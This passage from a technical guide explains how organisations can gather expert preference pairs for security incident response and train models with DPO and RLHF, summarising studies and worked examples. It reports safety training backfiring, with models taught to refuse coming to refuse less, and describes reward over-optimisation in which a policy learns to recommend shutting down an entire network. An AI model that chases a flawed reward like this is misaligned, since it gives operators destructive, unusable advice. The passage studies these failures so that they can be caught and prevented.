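The main cost is experts' time. The nurse practitioners who checked the simulated edits needed 22.5 hours for 75 judgements, or 18 minutes each. *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) offered experts $250 an hour to judge answers to questions about images, with three people judging each general-purpose pair. At those rates, three judgements on each of 500 cases would take 450 hours and cost about $112,500. Lambert puts the price of a smaller contract with a commercial data supplier at about $500,000, and expects buyers to discard a larger share of the early batches than of the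 later ones. A supplier's staff could not provide one organisation's judgement, so the organisation has to use its own analysts, who cannot work on alerts while they compare options.

A session also leaves out the conditions of real work. Nobody is tired or waiting for an answer, and the expert can't make one more phone call. People may choose the response they would like to defend to a manager, which could differ from what they would do when tired or rushed. An organisation may prefer its model to learn the more considered decision, but it should decide which it wants before collecting any data, because mixing the two kinds will produce contradictions.

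The people who select the cases also influence what the model learns. If they pick only dramatic intrusions, the experts will mostly choose strong responses, and the model may learn to overreact to ordinary alerts.

### Old decisions converted into pairs

Organisations often have records of many past decisions. Two studies at an Italian security company show what it takes to turn such records into training data. Both trained GPT-3.5 on correct answers instead of preference pairs. Newer models have long since overtaken GPT-3.5, so the accuracy figures are out of date, but the problems with the records are still relevant.

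The smaller study, *Leveraging Large Language Models for Preliminary Security Risk Analysis* (Esposito and Palagiano, 2024), started with 200 excerpts from the company's finished risk analyses. The researchers excluded 59 that were sensitive, hard to anonymise or unrepresentative. Each of the other 141 was labelled "yes" for a security risk, "no" for none, or "more" if the excerpt gave too little information. The researchers used 100 of these for training and validation. On the rest, the trained model was right 90% of the time, compared with 52.5% for the original model, and did better than six of seven human experts. The seventh, a security director with 45 years' experience, made no mistakes.

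In the larger study, *Beyond Words*, the task was to identify specific threats and vulnerabilities. Esposito, Palagiano and colleagues (2024) started with 300 scenarios, excluded 107 for similar reasons, and kept 193 unique ones, which gave 1,283 samples. The trained GPT-3.5 reached 83% accuracy, compared with 86% for the human experts. But reviewers judged none of the analyses from either the trained model or the experts actionable, meaning that none helped a reader understand the threat and do something about it. They judged 92% of the analyses from an untrained GPT-4 actionable. A sample record from the company names threats and vulnerabilities without recommending a response, so a model that imitates such records probably won't recommend one either.

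The records also missed risks. The company treated an analysis as finished once expert reviewers had written it and the client had accepted it. Esposito and colleagues let reviewers add to the answer key when a person or model found a genuine risk that the record had missed. GPT-3.5 with access to reference documents found such risks in two-thirds of the scenarios, while the trained version found none. A model trained on experts' past decisions can therefore pick up their blind spots as well as their judgement.

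The exclusions may introduce a further bias. The two studies left out 30% and 36% of the material they received. If the most sensitive cases also needed the most judgement, the remaining records make the experts' work look more routine than it was.

None of these records included a rejected alternative. In *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination*, Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2025) built a public training set of 68,000 incident response examples, each with one correct answer and no rejected alternative.

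Alert triage records are easy to turn into preference pairs. An analyst at the company that Chen and colleagues studied could either dismiss an alert or escalate it, so the recorded decision also shows which option was rejected. Most other incident decisions have many possible alternatives, and somebody has to reconstruct the one the expert rejected. A language model can write a plausible alternative, but the resulting pair records a comparison that nobody made. For example, an analyst who isolated a server may never have considered watching the intruder instead, or may have preferred to but lacked the staff. It is safer to have an expert confirm each reconstructed pair and to label it as reconstructed, so that the organisation can later test whether such pairs improve the model.

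### A full record of the payroll decision

Many of these problems come from recording too little information. The table shows a fuller record than the preference pair for the bank that decided to watch the intruder on its payroll server. The details are invented.

| Field | The bank's record | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Facts known at the time | At 19:20, someone is using an administrator's password from a new device and has opened the bank-details file. No changes so far. Changes need a second approval. A full team is on duty. The administrator is not answering the phone. | The model learns from the same information as the expert, and colleagues can judge the choice fairly. |
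| Both options | Isolate the server now, or watch for up to four hours while copying logs and memory, and isolate at once if the intruder moves to another system. | The pair has a real losing option. |
| Choice | Watch | The trainer knows which answer to make more likely. |
| Strength | Slightly better | The organisation can find close calls, discuss them or give them less weight. |
| Reason | "Cutting off one server warns them before we know what else they have." | A reviewer can check that the choice depended on the decision itself, not on wording or a missing fact. |
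| Rater's role | Incident response shift lead | The organisation can compare roles and train only on people with authority to decide. |
| Date | 30 September 2026 | Old choices can be tested against newer ones. |
| Policy in force | Version 4, which allows watching with legal approval | A change of rules can be told apart from a change of judgement. |
| Later outcome | At 23:10 the team found the intruder on two file servers and isolated all three machines. Salaries went out on time. | The organisation can study which choices worked. |

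Some fields are worth keeping even if training ignores them at first. Lambert notes that early work on language models recorded strength of preference on an eight-point scale, then reduced it to a simple choice for training. An organisation that stores only the choice can't recover the strength later. The analyst's stated reason is useful for checking the pair but makes a poor training target, because analysts often reach the right decision and explain it badly.

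The outcome needs the most care because the bank knows what happened when it watched the server, but can never know what would have happened if it had isolated the server at 19:20. One night's outcome, good or bad, is weak evidence about whether watching was right. The case description should leave out the outcome, since analysts don't have it when they decide.

Extra fields can also help an organisation choose which cases to label next. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) attached notes to preference pairs from public datasets. The notes recorded the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice was, and what a good answer needed. When their reward model got a pair wrong, they used these notes to find similar pairs for further labelling. If a bank's model kept misjudging cases in which payments were due within hours, the bank could find more of those cases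 to label in the same way.

### Designing the comparison

The two options should be realistic and differ mainly in the decision at issue. Lambert warns that a response's opening, length and formatting can sway the people comparing answers. If a crisp paragraph recommends isolation and a rambling page recommends watching, the expert's choice is weak evidence of which action they prefer. For questions that tested specialist knowledge, Yasunaga and colleagues took the right and the wrong answer from the same model so that differences in style wouldn't affect the comparison. The bank could likewise have one model write both options at the same length, each with the best honest argument for its action. Neither action should be an obviously weak choice. Nearly everyone would isolate the server rather than ignore the alert, so the model would learn nothing particular to the bank from that pair.

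Experts may also favour whichever option they read first, so the software should randomise the order and record it. If experts choose the first option 60% of the time across many randomised pairs, position is affecting their choices.

Sometimes both options are equally good, and forcing experts to choose between two nearly identical options mostly adds noise. Yasunaga and colleagues let their experts record a tie, and dropped pairs that most experts marked as ties or on which all three disagreed. This makes sense for a benchmark, which needs clear answers. A company should keep the ties, at least for testing, because they identify cases where its model should not be confident.

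"Neither", by contrast, means that both options are unacceptable. Without that answer, an expert shown two dangerous responses must mark one as better, and training will make it more likely. As Lambert explains, the winner in a pair only has to be better than the alternative shown, so it may still be wrong. Yasunaga and colleagues dealt with this by asking whether each answer was correct, as well as which was better. A security team could ask whether each response is acceptable and invite anyone who rejects both to write a third, which is then ranked above both, as a new comment was on the Stanford course. The Italian study's "more" label, for experts who can't decide without another fact, is also worth copying. If several experts choose it, the case description needs fixing.

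Written criteria help experts answer the same question. Liu and colleagues gave human annotators general principles, rules for each type of task and a guideline for the individual case. Annotators could consult search engines and language models but had to make the final judgement themselves. For the payroll server, the criteria might list pay, the risk of the attack spreading, evidence, staffing and legal limits as factors to consider, but should not rank them. If the guideline tells experts to isolate the server when in doubt, their choices will mainly reflect that instruction, which the organisation could have put in a written skill for far less money.

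Tired experts may start to choose by habit. Lambert lists the effect of repetitive labelling on people's preferences as an open question, so there is no well-tested limit on session length. At 18 minutes per judgement, an expert can get through six or seven cases in two hours. Varying the order of cases between experts would at least prevent the same cases from always coming last.

Hindsight is a particular danger when experts judge real incidents. An expert who knows that an intruder later encrypted the whole network will find it obvious that the team should have isolated the first server. The organisers should end the case file at the moment of decision and, if possible, use experts who did not work on the incident. Time-stamped logs and messages are better sources than final incident reports, whose writers already knew the outcome. Experts should also record their choices before discussing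 them with colleagues.

### Whether the choices reflect settled preferences

Careful design can't guarantee that an expert has a preference to record. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many responses used in preference training are not preferences. They draw on sixty years of research showing that people answer questions on which they have no opinion, and often construct a preference on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind. People may also interpret a word such as "helpful" differently. Training treats all these responses as evidence of what people value.

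The evidence comes from two datasets in which people rated material on a 100-point scale. In the first, PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which someone had rated the same exchange more than once and the scores differed by at least 15 points. They classed 25 of these (57%) as non-attitudes, meaning that there was no real opinion behind the score. One person had rated the same exchange of greetings at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers had selected the 44 cases for being inconsistent, so the 57% figure does not apply to ratings in general.

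In the second dataset, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful various requests were. Some requests were reworded versions of others. The same person's scores for two versions of a request differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases, and by more than 30 points in 17%. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to another version of it.

Security experts comparing two responses to an incident are better placed than these raters because they have relevant training, know the organisation, and are choosing between concrete options. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that preferences are probably stable when one answer is clearly better, but those are the cases where an organisation least needs training. People tend to construct a preference as they answer when a decision is unfamiliar and sets several reasonable aims against each other, as the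 payroll decision does. The objection is therefore strongest for the decisions that an organisation most wants to teach.

A constructed preference can still be worth learning. If an analyst chooses isolation over watching the intruder in 75% of similar cases, the two options' scores differ by about 1.1 points under the Bradley–Terry model. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that training on such a weak preference can be defensible. Whether it is depends on what causes the other 25%. If the analyst watches the intruder when more colleagues are on duty, the variation is part of the judgement. But if the word "evidence" in the first line is what changes the analyst's choice, the trained model will learn a quirk of the wording.

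An organisation can test for this by giving experts some cases again after a few weeks, with the options swapped or the text reworded. Repeating 50 of 500 cases adds only 10% to the work. If experts reverse 10 of the 50 choices, the underlying rate of reversal is probably between 11% and 33%, which is precise enough to show whether there is a serious problem. The organisation can ask the expert what changed for each reversal. The expert may point to a fact missing from the record, or may decide that both options were acceptable all along.

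Discarding the less consistent experts is risky because it can change the standard a model learns. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters scored requests about 13 points higher for harm than the rest, and removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing them would produce a better model. Part of the link between consistency and higher harm scores may be mechanical, since a person who rates nearly everything at 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Similarly, an analyst who always isolates the server will pass every consistency test without weighing the details of any case.

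### Keeping incident data inside the organisation

Incident records can contain employees' names, stolen passwords and unfixed weaknesses. Some organisations are not allowed to send these records to an outside supplier, so they have to collect preferences and train the model on their own machines. Many of these organisations can afford the hardware. Hammar and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model for incident response on four graphics cards, and the Stanford model needed three.

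However, the Stanford pipeline also relied on GPT-4o, which does not run locally. GPT-4o wrote one of the two suggestions and picked out the main points in each student's work before the smaller model commented on it. To keep the whole pipeline local, a bank that copied the design would need to run its own models for both jobs.

Keeping the data in-house also reduces the need to exclude cases. The researchers in the Italian studies removed sensitive material because they wanted to publish their data so that others could repeat the work. A company training a private model can keep those cases, as long as it restricts access to the records and the trained model.

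Redaction is still sensible, but it can remove facts the expert needs to judge a case. If someone replaces a server's name with "a server", the expert can no longer see that salaries depend on it. Replacing the name with "payroll server, shares a login directory with patient records" hides it but keeps those facts.

An organisation can also protect its real cases by using invented ones. Hammar and colleagues ran attacks on a test network to produce 500 examples, then had two commercial models generate the rest of their 68,000 examples. An organisation can invent incidents in the same way, as long as its own experts choose between the responses. If an outside model makes those choices too, the organisation will be training on that model's tolerance for risk.

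## How direct preference optimisation learns from expert pairs

Once an organisation has preference pairs, it can train a model on them with DPO. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) showed that the model's own probabilities can replace the scores that RLHF gets from a separate reward model.

### From scores to a loss

The starting point is the balance that preference training tries to make as large as possible:

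average score of the policy's answers − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

If the scores r(x,y) are known, there is an exact formula for the best policy, π*:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x,y) / β ) / Z(x)

The formula multiplies the reference model's probability for an answer by a factor that grows with the answer's score. A smaller beta makes that factor grow faster. Z(x), the normaliser, is the sum of these products over every possible answer to the case, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

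We can check that this policy, π*, is the best one by rewriting the original quantity as β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the divergence in the second reaches its minimum of zero when π equals π*.

This formula explains the earlier example in which a beta of 2 limited isolation to 62%. The reference model recommended isolating and watching equally often, and isolating scored 1 while watching scored 0. The products are 0.5 × e^0.5 = 0.82 for isolating and 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for watching. Z is their sum, 1.32, and 0.82 is 62% of it.

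A trainer can't use this formula directly, because nobody knows the scores and Z requires a sum over every text the model could write. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged it to give the score in terms of the policy:

r(x,y) = β · log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β · log Z(x)

In the example, the first term is 0.44 for isolating and −0.56 for watching. The second term is 0.56 for both, which brings the scores back to 1 and 0.

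The normaliser is the same for every answer to a case, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two scores. Subtracting one score from the other therefore cancels it. In the example, 0.44 − (−0.56) gives the correct gap of 1 without anyone having to calculate Z. For a preference pair, the difference between the scores is the margin:

margin = β · [ log( π(chosen|x) / π_ref(chosen|x) ) − log( π(rejected|x) / π_ref(rejected|x) ) ]

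Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that the expert prefers the chosen answer is sigmoid(margin). DPO looks for the policy that makes the experts' recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of this loss over all the pairs:

loss = −log sigmoid(margin)

A computer can calculate all of this by running both answers through the policy and the frozen reference model and adding up each answer's token log-probabilities.

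The derivation assumes that experts choose as the Bradley–Terry model describes, that training finds the best policy, and that the pairs cover the answers that matter. Real training meets these conditions only roughly, and poor coverage causes the most trouble.

### What training does to one pair

Each training step uses the gradient to adjust the model in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. In DPO, one part of the gradient raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and another lowers that of the rejected one. A weight equal to sigmoid(−margin) scales both parts. This weight is the probability, according to the current margin, that the expert would have picked the rejected answer. Training therefore makes large adjustments for pairs the model ranks in the wrong order and small ones for pairs it has already learned. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler method without this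 weighting could make a model's writing degenerate.

The table follows one pair from the hospital, where the analyst preferred isolating the server to watching it. Beta is 0.1.

| Situation | Change in log-probability of chosen answer | Change in log-probability of rejected answer | Margin | Loss | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.5 |
| Chosen rises, rejected falls | +2 | −3 | 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.378 |
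| Chosen falls, rejected rises | −2 | +3 | −0.5 | 0.974 | 0.622 |
| Both fall | −1 | −6 | 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.378 |

At the start, the policy is identical to the reference model, so the margin is zero. In the second row, the chosen answer has become about 7.4 times as likely and the rejected one about a twentieth as likely. The difference between their log-probabilities has therefore increased by 5, and multiplying this by a beta of 0.1 gives a margin of 0.5.

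In the last row the two answers have also moved apart by 5, so the margin, loss and gradient weight are the same as in the second row. But the analyst's preferred answer is now only 37% as likely as before training. The loss depends only on the gap between the two answers, so it can fall while both become less likely.

### Likelihood displacement

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this fall in the preferred answer's probability "likelihood displacement". Probabilities must add up to 1, so other answers become more likely. The effect is harmless if the model now writes "disconnect the server" where it used to write "isolate the server". Razin and colleagues call it catastrophic if the probability shifts to answers with the opposite meaning.

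Training a model to prefer an answer can make that answer less likely, with the probability moving either to an opposite answer or to a variant of the preferred one. Researchers produced both results in very simple tests, training small models on a single question with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, and "Yes" became more likely. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the answers that gained were variants such as "yes" in lower case.

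A model chooses its next word by comparing its internal state with a vector, or list of numbers, for each word in its vocabulary. DPO pushes the internal state in the direction of the chosen word's vector minus the rejected word's. If "No" is chosen over "Never", the subtraction cancels much of what the two vectors share, because the words have similar meanings, and the remaining direction may favour "Yes".

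In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) found another cause in the loss. The penalty for moving away from the reference model is supposed to cover every possible answer, but they proved that a penalty covering only the answers in the training pairs would produce exactly the same DPO loss. Under this narrower penalty, if some answer outside the pair scores at least as high as both answers in it, the best policy cuts both to 37% of their original probability or less. The last row of the table shows the same fall for the chosen answer.

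Displacement is not limited to the training examples. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that it also appears on test data.

In the most worrying result, Razin and colleagues used DPO to train two chat models to refuse unsafe requests more often, but both models came to refuse less often. For each request, they sampled two answers from the model and marked a refusal as better than compliance. The models already refused most requests, so in more than 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals. After training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused 33.4% of the training requests, down from 74.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT refused 54.8%, down from 80.5%.

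A security team could make the same mistake by asking experts to choose between two versions of the same decision. If most pairs compare "isolate now" with "isolate in ten minutes", training could make the model more likely to choose watching, although no expert preferred it. Pairs that compare isolating with watching are probably safer. Razin and colleagues found that pairs with one refusal and one compliant answer tended to cause less displacement than pairs with two refusals or two compliant answers.

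It is still sensible to match the two options in length and style. Any opening words they share cancel out of the margin, so the comparison depends only on the part where they differ. But the model also represents matched answers more similarly, which can increase displacement. The loss can fall even when displacement occurs, so the organisation should check how often the model recommends each action before and after training, using cases outside the training set.

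### How well the remedies work

Razin and colleagues propose removing the pairs most likely to cause displacement. They identify these pairs with the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score, which uses the model's internal states to measure how similar the two answers in a pair are. In their tests, the score correctly ranked groups of pairs by how much displacement they caused, while counting differences in wording did not. Calculating the score takes one pass through the data and no training.

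Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the fall in refusals. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but refusals fell again when more were kept. At those rates, an organisation with 500 pairs would keep between 25 and 75, after paying experts to judge all 500. It makes more sense to calculate the scores before the experts see the pairs and replace the most similar ones.

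Another option is to add an SFT term to the loss, which directly rewards the model for keeping the chosen answer likely. In the refusal experiment, this also prevented the fall but raised refusals less than filtering did. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, tested many variants of DPO on general questions, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. On one benchmark, a Llama-3-8B model trained with CPO, a variant that includes an SFT term, won 4.3% of comparisons with GPT-4-Turbo after adjustment for length, while one trained with plain DPO won 9.4%. CPO also drops the reference model, so the SFT term may not be the reason for the lower win rate.

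Pang and colleagues got better results with MixDPO, which applies DPO to pairs with a clear winner and then SFT to the winning answers from close pairs. It won 14.4% of comparisons on the same benchmark, but did worse than plain DPO on a second benchmark, Arena-Hard, scoring 16.6% against 20.4%. MixDPO did best when about a tenth of the pairs were treated as close. Treating half of them as close cut its score on the first benchmark to 3.8%.

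An organisation that records how strongly its experts prefer an answer could sort its pairs this way. But SFT on a slightly preferred answer makes sense only if that answer is good enough to imitate. If the expert found both responses poor, the trainer should leave the pair out or use a better answer the expert has written.

The loss can also directly include the strength of each preference. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026) subtract a multiple of the rating gap, the amount by which the chosen answer is better, from the DPO margin. The model then has to separate two answers further when the preference is stronger. On two general benchmarks, this method had the highest win rates of those they compared, averaged over three models. They also proved that it tolerates some error in the ratings, which matters because a label such as "slightly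 better" only roughly indicates the size of the gap.

Pipano and colleagues changed the penalty instead. Their method, SquaredPO, raises the effective beta for an answer as that answer becomes less likely, which strengthens the pull back towards the reference model. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarise Reddit posts and had GPT-4 compare its summaries with the original model's. The table gives the share of comparisons that each trained model won.

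| Passes through the training data | DPO | SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 51.0% |

SquaredPO avoided the decline but hardly improved on the original model. Under DPO, 99.6% of the chosen summaries that became less likely in the first pass became even less likely in every later pass, compared with 4.2% under SquaredPO. These results are for one model and one dataset, with settings that are standard for DPO.

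Stopping training early would have avoided most of the damage with no downside. The DPO loss keeps falling as the margin between the preferred and rejected answers grows, and it never reaches zero, so repeated passes through the same pairs can keep widening that margin long after the model has learned the preference. An organisation can save a copy of the model after each pass and keep the one that best matches its experts on cases held back from training.

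None of these experiments used experts' operational decisions. They support checking for displacement and choosing distinct pairs, but they don't show which variant of DPO would work best for a security team. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites several studies in which DPO made models worse at mathematics and reasoning, where few answers are correct, so probability that a correct answer loses is likely to go to wrong ones. If the model also has to analyse logs, the team should therefore test that skill before and after training.

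### Physicians' triage decisions

The closest test of DPO on professional decisions comes from medicine. *Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine* (Savage, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compared SFT alone with SFT followed by DPO on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B v2. In one task, the model had to decide whether a physician or a medical assistant should reply to a patient's message to Stanford's outpatient clinics, and whether the message was urgent.

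One physician, Savage himself, labelled 2,400 messages using written criteria. The researchers removed messages that were ambiguous or needed no reply, leaving 1,800. They used 1,300 for training, 300 for checking progress and choosing settings, and 200 for the final test. In each pair, the physician's decision was the chosen answer and the alternative was the rejected one. For example, if he assigned a message to a physician, the rejected answer assigned it to a medical assistant.

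The researchers scored these decisions with F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. If the task is to find messages that need a physician, precision is the share of messages the model sends to physicians that need one, and recall is the share of messages needing a physician that the model sends to one. F1 is calculated as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is low if either is low. For example, a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.5 give an F1 of 0.64.

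They also tested three other tasks. In the first, the model identified possible urinary infections using a fixed rule that required both white blood cells in the urine and urinary symptoms. In the second, it answered open-ended questions from medical licensing exams, and in the third, it summarised hospital discharge notes. The table gives the results for the original model, after SFT, and after both SFT and DPO.

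| Task and measure | Llama 3 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the responder, F1 | 0.55, 0.58, 0.74 | 0.49, 0.52, 0.66 |
| Judging urgency, F1 | 0.81, 0.79, 0.91 | 0.88, 0.87, 0.85 |
| Urinary infection rule, F1 | 0.63, 0.98, 0.95 | 0.73, 0.97, 0.97 |
| Exam questions, accuracy | 7%, 28%, 36% | 22%, 33%, 40% |
| Summaries, score out of 5 | 4.11, 4.21, 4.34 | 3.93, 3.98, 4.08 |

DPO clearly improved the choice of responder on both models. The paper gives two different SFT scores for Mistral on this task, one of them 0.58, but DPO's 0.66 is higher than both. For urgency, DPO helped Llama 3 but not Mistral, which did slightly better with no training. For the infection rule, SFT on 300 examples was enough, and DPO added nothing.

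Savage and colleagues suggest that SFT strengthens simple associations between words, while DPO's rejected answers help a model learn subtler patterns. That may partly explain the results on the exam questions, where the rejected answer was a specific wrong diagnosis or treatment. It is less convincing for triage, where there were only two possible responders. The chosen answer determines the rejected one, so the pair contains no information that the SFT example lacked. The improvement there must come from how DPO uses the same labels, or from the additional round of training. Testing an SFT model given an equally long second round would have helped to separate these explanations.

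The triage result is encouraging for an organisation with modest data, because 1,300 decisions were enough to improve small models substantially. But the test measured agreement with one physician on messages he found clear, so it is weak evidence about cases where experienced people may disagree, such as whether to isolate a payroll server. The F1 score also doesn't show which kind of mistake remains. A clinic would need to know how many urgent messages the model missed, just as a security team would need to know what share of real threats its model caught.

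The summary scores are weaker evidence than the triage results because GPT-4 both wrote the preferred summaries and graded the models' summaries. A higher score may partly reflect a closer match to GPT-4's style.

### What exists for incident response

No published study appears to have used direct preference optimisation to train an incident-response model on real responders' choices between actions. The published incident-response models use supervised fine-tuning instead.

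During an incident, the planner that Hammar and colleagues trained on their 68,000 examples looks up current threat information, generates several possible actions and predicts the consequences of each. It then picks the action with the shortest expected recovery time. In tests on published incident logs, it recovered up to 22% faster than much larger commercial models.

Gao, Hammar and Li (2026), in *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response*, trained a similar 14-billion-parameter model with SFT on 50,000 examples. The model tracks six stages of recovery, from containing the attack to restoring services, and revises its plan when new alerts differ from its predictions. Its recovery times were up to 23% shorter than those of leading general-purpose models.

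Both systems optimise for the fastest recovery. Speed is a reasonable general goal, but it leaves out much of what makes a judgement specific to an organisation. The bank accepts a later recovery so that it can watch the intruder on its payroll server and find other compromised systems. A planner that minimises recovery time won't necessarily give that benefit the same weight as the bank does.

Some security models include a DPO stage, but it doesn't use responders' preferences. *RedSage* (2026) describes a general cybersecurity model whose preference pairs came from Tulu 3, a public dataset for general assistants. *MiST* (2026) also reports using a general dataset, and describes the DPO stage as general alignment that is not meant to add security skills. The pairs in *SecureCAI* (2026) are about security, but they teach a model to resist malicious instructions hidden in the material it analyses.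 The system ranks candidate answers by written principles instead of experts' choices.

Analysts' preferences have been used more for ranking alerts. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of the field, describes systems trained on these preferences with RLHF. It also reports that nobody has yet systematically compared RLHF on expert preferences with instruction tuning or further training on security text.

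The dataset that Wei and colleagues released with their triage system could be used to build incident-response pairs. It records, step by step, investigations by analysts in working security teams, including the output of their tools. Each step shows what the analyst did next, but someone would still have to add a realistic alternative and ask an expert to compare the two.

### Conditions for training with DPO

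SFT should normally come first. Rafailov and colleagues start from a model trained on examples of the task, and if none is available, they make one by running SFT on the chosen answers. In its documentation, OpenAI also recommends running SFT on some or all of the preferred answers before DPO. SFT alone also gives the organisation a cheaper model to test, and it would have been enough for the urinary infection rule.

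Beta has no standard value. Rafailov and colleagues tried values from 0.05 to 5 in one experiment, Savage and colleagues tried 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, and Pipano and colleagues used 0.01. The right choice depends on the data and the starting model, so an organisation should try several values and compare the results on cases held back from training.

Beta also controls how strongly the model exaggerates a majority preference. Suppose experts choose isolation in 75% of similar cases, and the reference model recommends each action half the time. With a beta of 1, the best policy recommends isolation 75% of the time, the same as the experts. With a beta of 0.1, it recommends isolation more than 99.99% of the time. An organisation may want this from a model that has to give one recommendation. But if the low-beta model gives the same answer nearly every time it is asked, that doesn't mean the experts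 found the decision easy.

The pairs should reflect what the current model is likely to write. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that an answer that never appears in the pairs provides no preference signal. If the model often recommends shutting down the whole network and no pair includes that response, the experts have had no chance to reject it. Sampling answers from the model reveals such habits, and sampling again after each round of training, as the Stanford grading system did, reveals new ones.

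However, two samples from the same model will often recommend the same action, as they did in the refusal experiment. It is better to draw several answers for each case and show the experts two that recommend different actions. If the model never suggests watching the intruder, someone can write that option or prompt the model to argue for it. Pairs from other sources can also work. Razin and colleagues found no displacement when they trained on answers from a varied set of models, labelled by human raters.

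Organisations can run DPO on their own hardware if they use an open-weight model. Savage and colleagues trained each model on a single A100, a data-centre graphics card, using free software libraries. For the infection task, 1,000 training steps took about 50 minutes with DPO and 20 with SFT. For summaries, they took 160 minutes with DPO and 50 with SFT. DPO is slower partly because it processes two answers for every case and compares them with the reference model. At this scale, the experts' time is likely to cost far more than the computing.

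Hosted training is a less dependable option. OpenAI offers DPO through its fine-tuning platform, but is winding the platform down and has closed it to new users. Eligible existing customers can start training jobs only until 6 January 2027. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini shut down on 14 January 2027, along with every fine-tuned version of them, so a version trained on the last permitted day would work for about a week. Before using any other hosted service, an organisation should find out how long the supplier will keep the base model running and whether it can download the trained weights. It should also keep its preference pairs in a form it can reuse to train another model.

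## How reinforcement learning from a reward model works, and how it compares

RLHF starts from the same preference pairs as DPO but adds a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the policy so that its answers score higher. This takes more computing and staff time than DPO, but the policy can learn from answers no expert has compared and cases no expert has labelled.

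### The training loop

The reward model usually begins as a copy of the language model. The trainer replaces its last layer, which assigns a probability to every possible next token, with one that outputs a single number for a case and a complete answer. Training then minimises this loss over the experts' pairs:

loss = −log sigmoid( r(chosen) − r(rejected) )

The reward model's loss has the same form as the DPO loss, but uses the difference between two scores instead of the margin. If the reward model scores isolating the payroll server at 2 and watching it at 0, the loss is 0.13 when the analyst preferred isolating it and 2.13 when the analyst preferred watching it.

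The trainer then freezes the reward model and repeats four steps:

1. Sample several answers to a case from the current policy.
2. Score each answer with the reward model.
3. Subtract the penalty for moving away from the reference model, β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ).
4. Make answers with above-average results more likely and the others less likely.

At the start of training the penalty is zero. If the policy writes four answers that score 2, 2, 0 and 2.5, the average is 1.625. The update makes the answer below the average less likely and the three above it more likely, with the biggest increase for the one that scored 2.5. The next round samples from the updated policy, so the training data changes as the model does, whereas standard DPO reuses the same pairs.

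The best-known algorithm for the last step is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far one update can move the policy. PPO also trains another model, the critic, to estimate the expected score. Newer algorithms such as group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) and REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) need no critic because they compare several answers to the same case, as in the example above.

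The cases in this loop don't need expert labels. An organisation with 500 labelled pairs and 20,000 old alerts could fit the reward model to the pairs, then sample answers to all the alerts. *TIGER* (2026) applies this approach to one researcher's taste in research ideas. It learns that taste from a fixed set of the researcher's judgements, then trains a model to generate ideas without collecting more judgements.

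### A third response, and an error in its score

Suppose the hospital's analysts have compared only two responses, isolating the payroll server and watching it. During training, the policy generates a third, restricting the server to the one connection it needs to pay salaries. That would cut the intruder off from patient records and let the payroll run. If the reward model has learned from other pairs that these analysts protect clinical systems first and avoid disruption where they can, it may score the new response above the other two. DPO would get no direct signal about this response until someone put it in a pair.

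The reward model can also be badly wrong about responses it has never seen. For example, the hospital's analysts may have chosen whichever response disconnected more in nearly all their pairs. A reward model could fit those pairs by learning that more disconnection is always better. It would then give its highest score to shutting down the hospital's entire network, which no analyst would accept.

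The table uses invented scores and starting probabilities. The last two columns apply the DPO derivation's formula for the best policy, which also holds for RLHF.

| Response | Reward model's score | Reference model | Best policy, beta of 1 | Best policy, beta of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate the server | 2 | 45% | 65.9% | 1.9% |
| Watch the intruder | 0 | 44.9% | 8.9% | under 0.1% |
| Restrict the server to one connection | 2.5 | 10% | 24.1% | 5.1% |
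| Shut down the whole network | 4 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 93.0% |

With a beta of 1, the policy mostly recommends isolation and suggests the useful third response more often than before. With a beta of 0.2, it nearly always recommends the shutdown. The average score rises from 1.2 for the reference model to 3.9, but the advice becomes unusable. This is over-optimisation, in which the score keeps rising after the answers have stopped improving. A short training run might avoid this by chance, because an update can favour the shutdown only after the policy has sampled it at least once. In a longer run, the policy will probably sample it.

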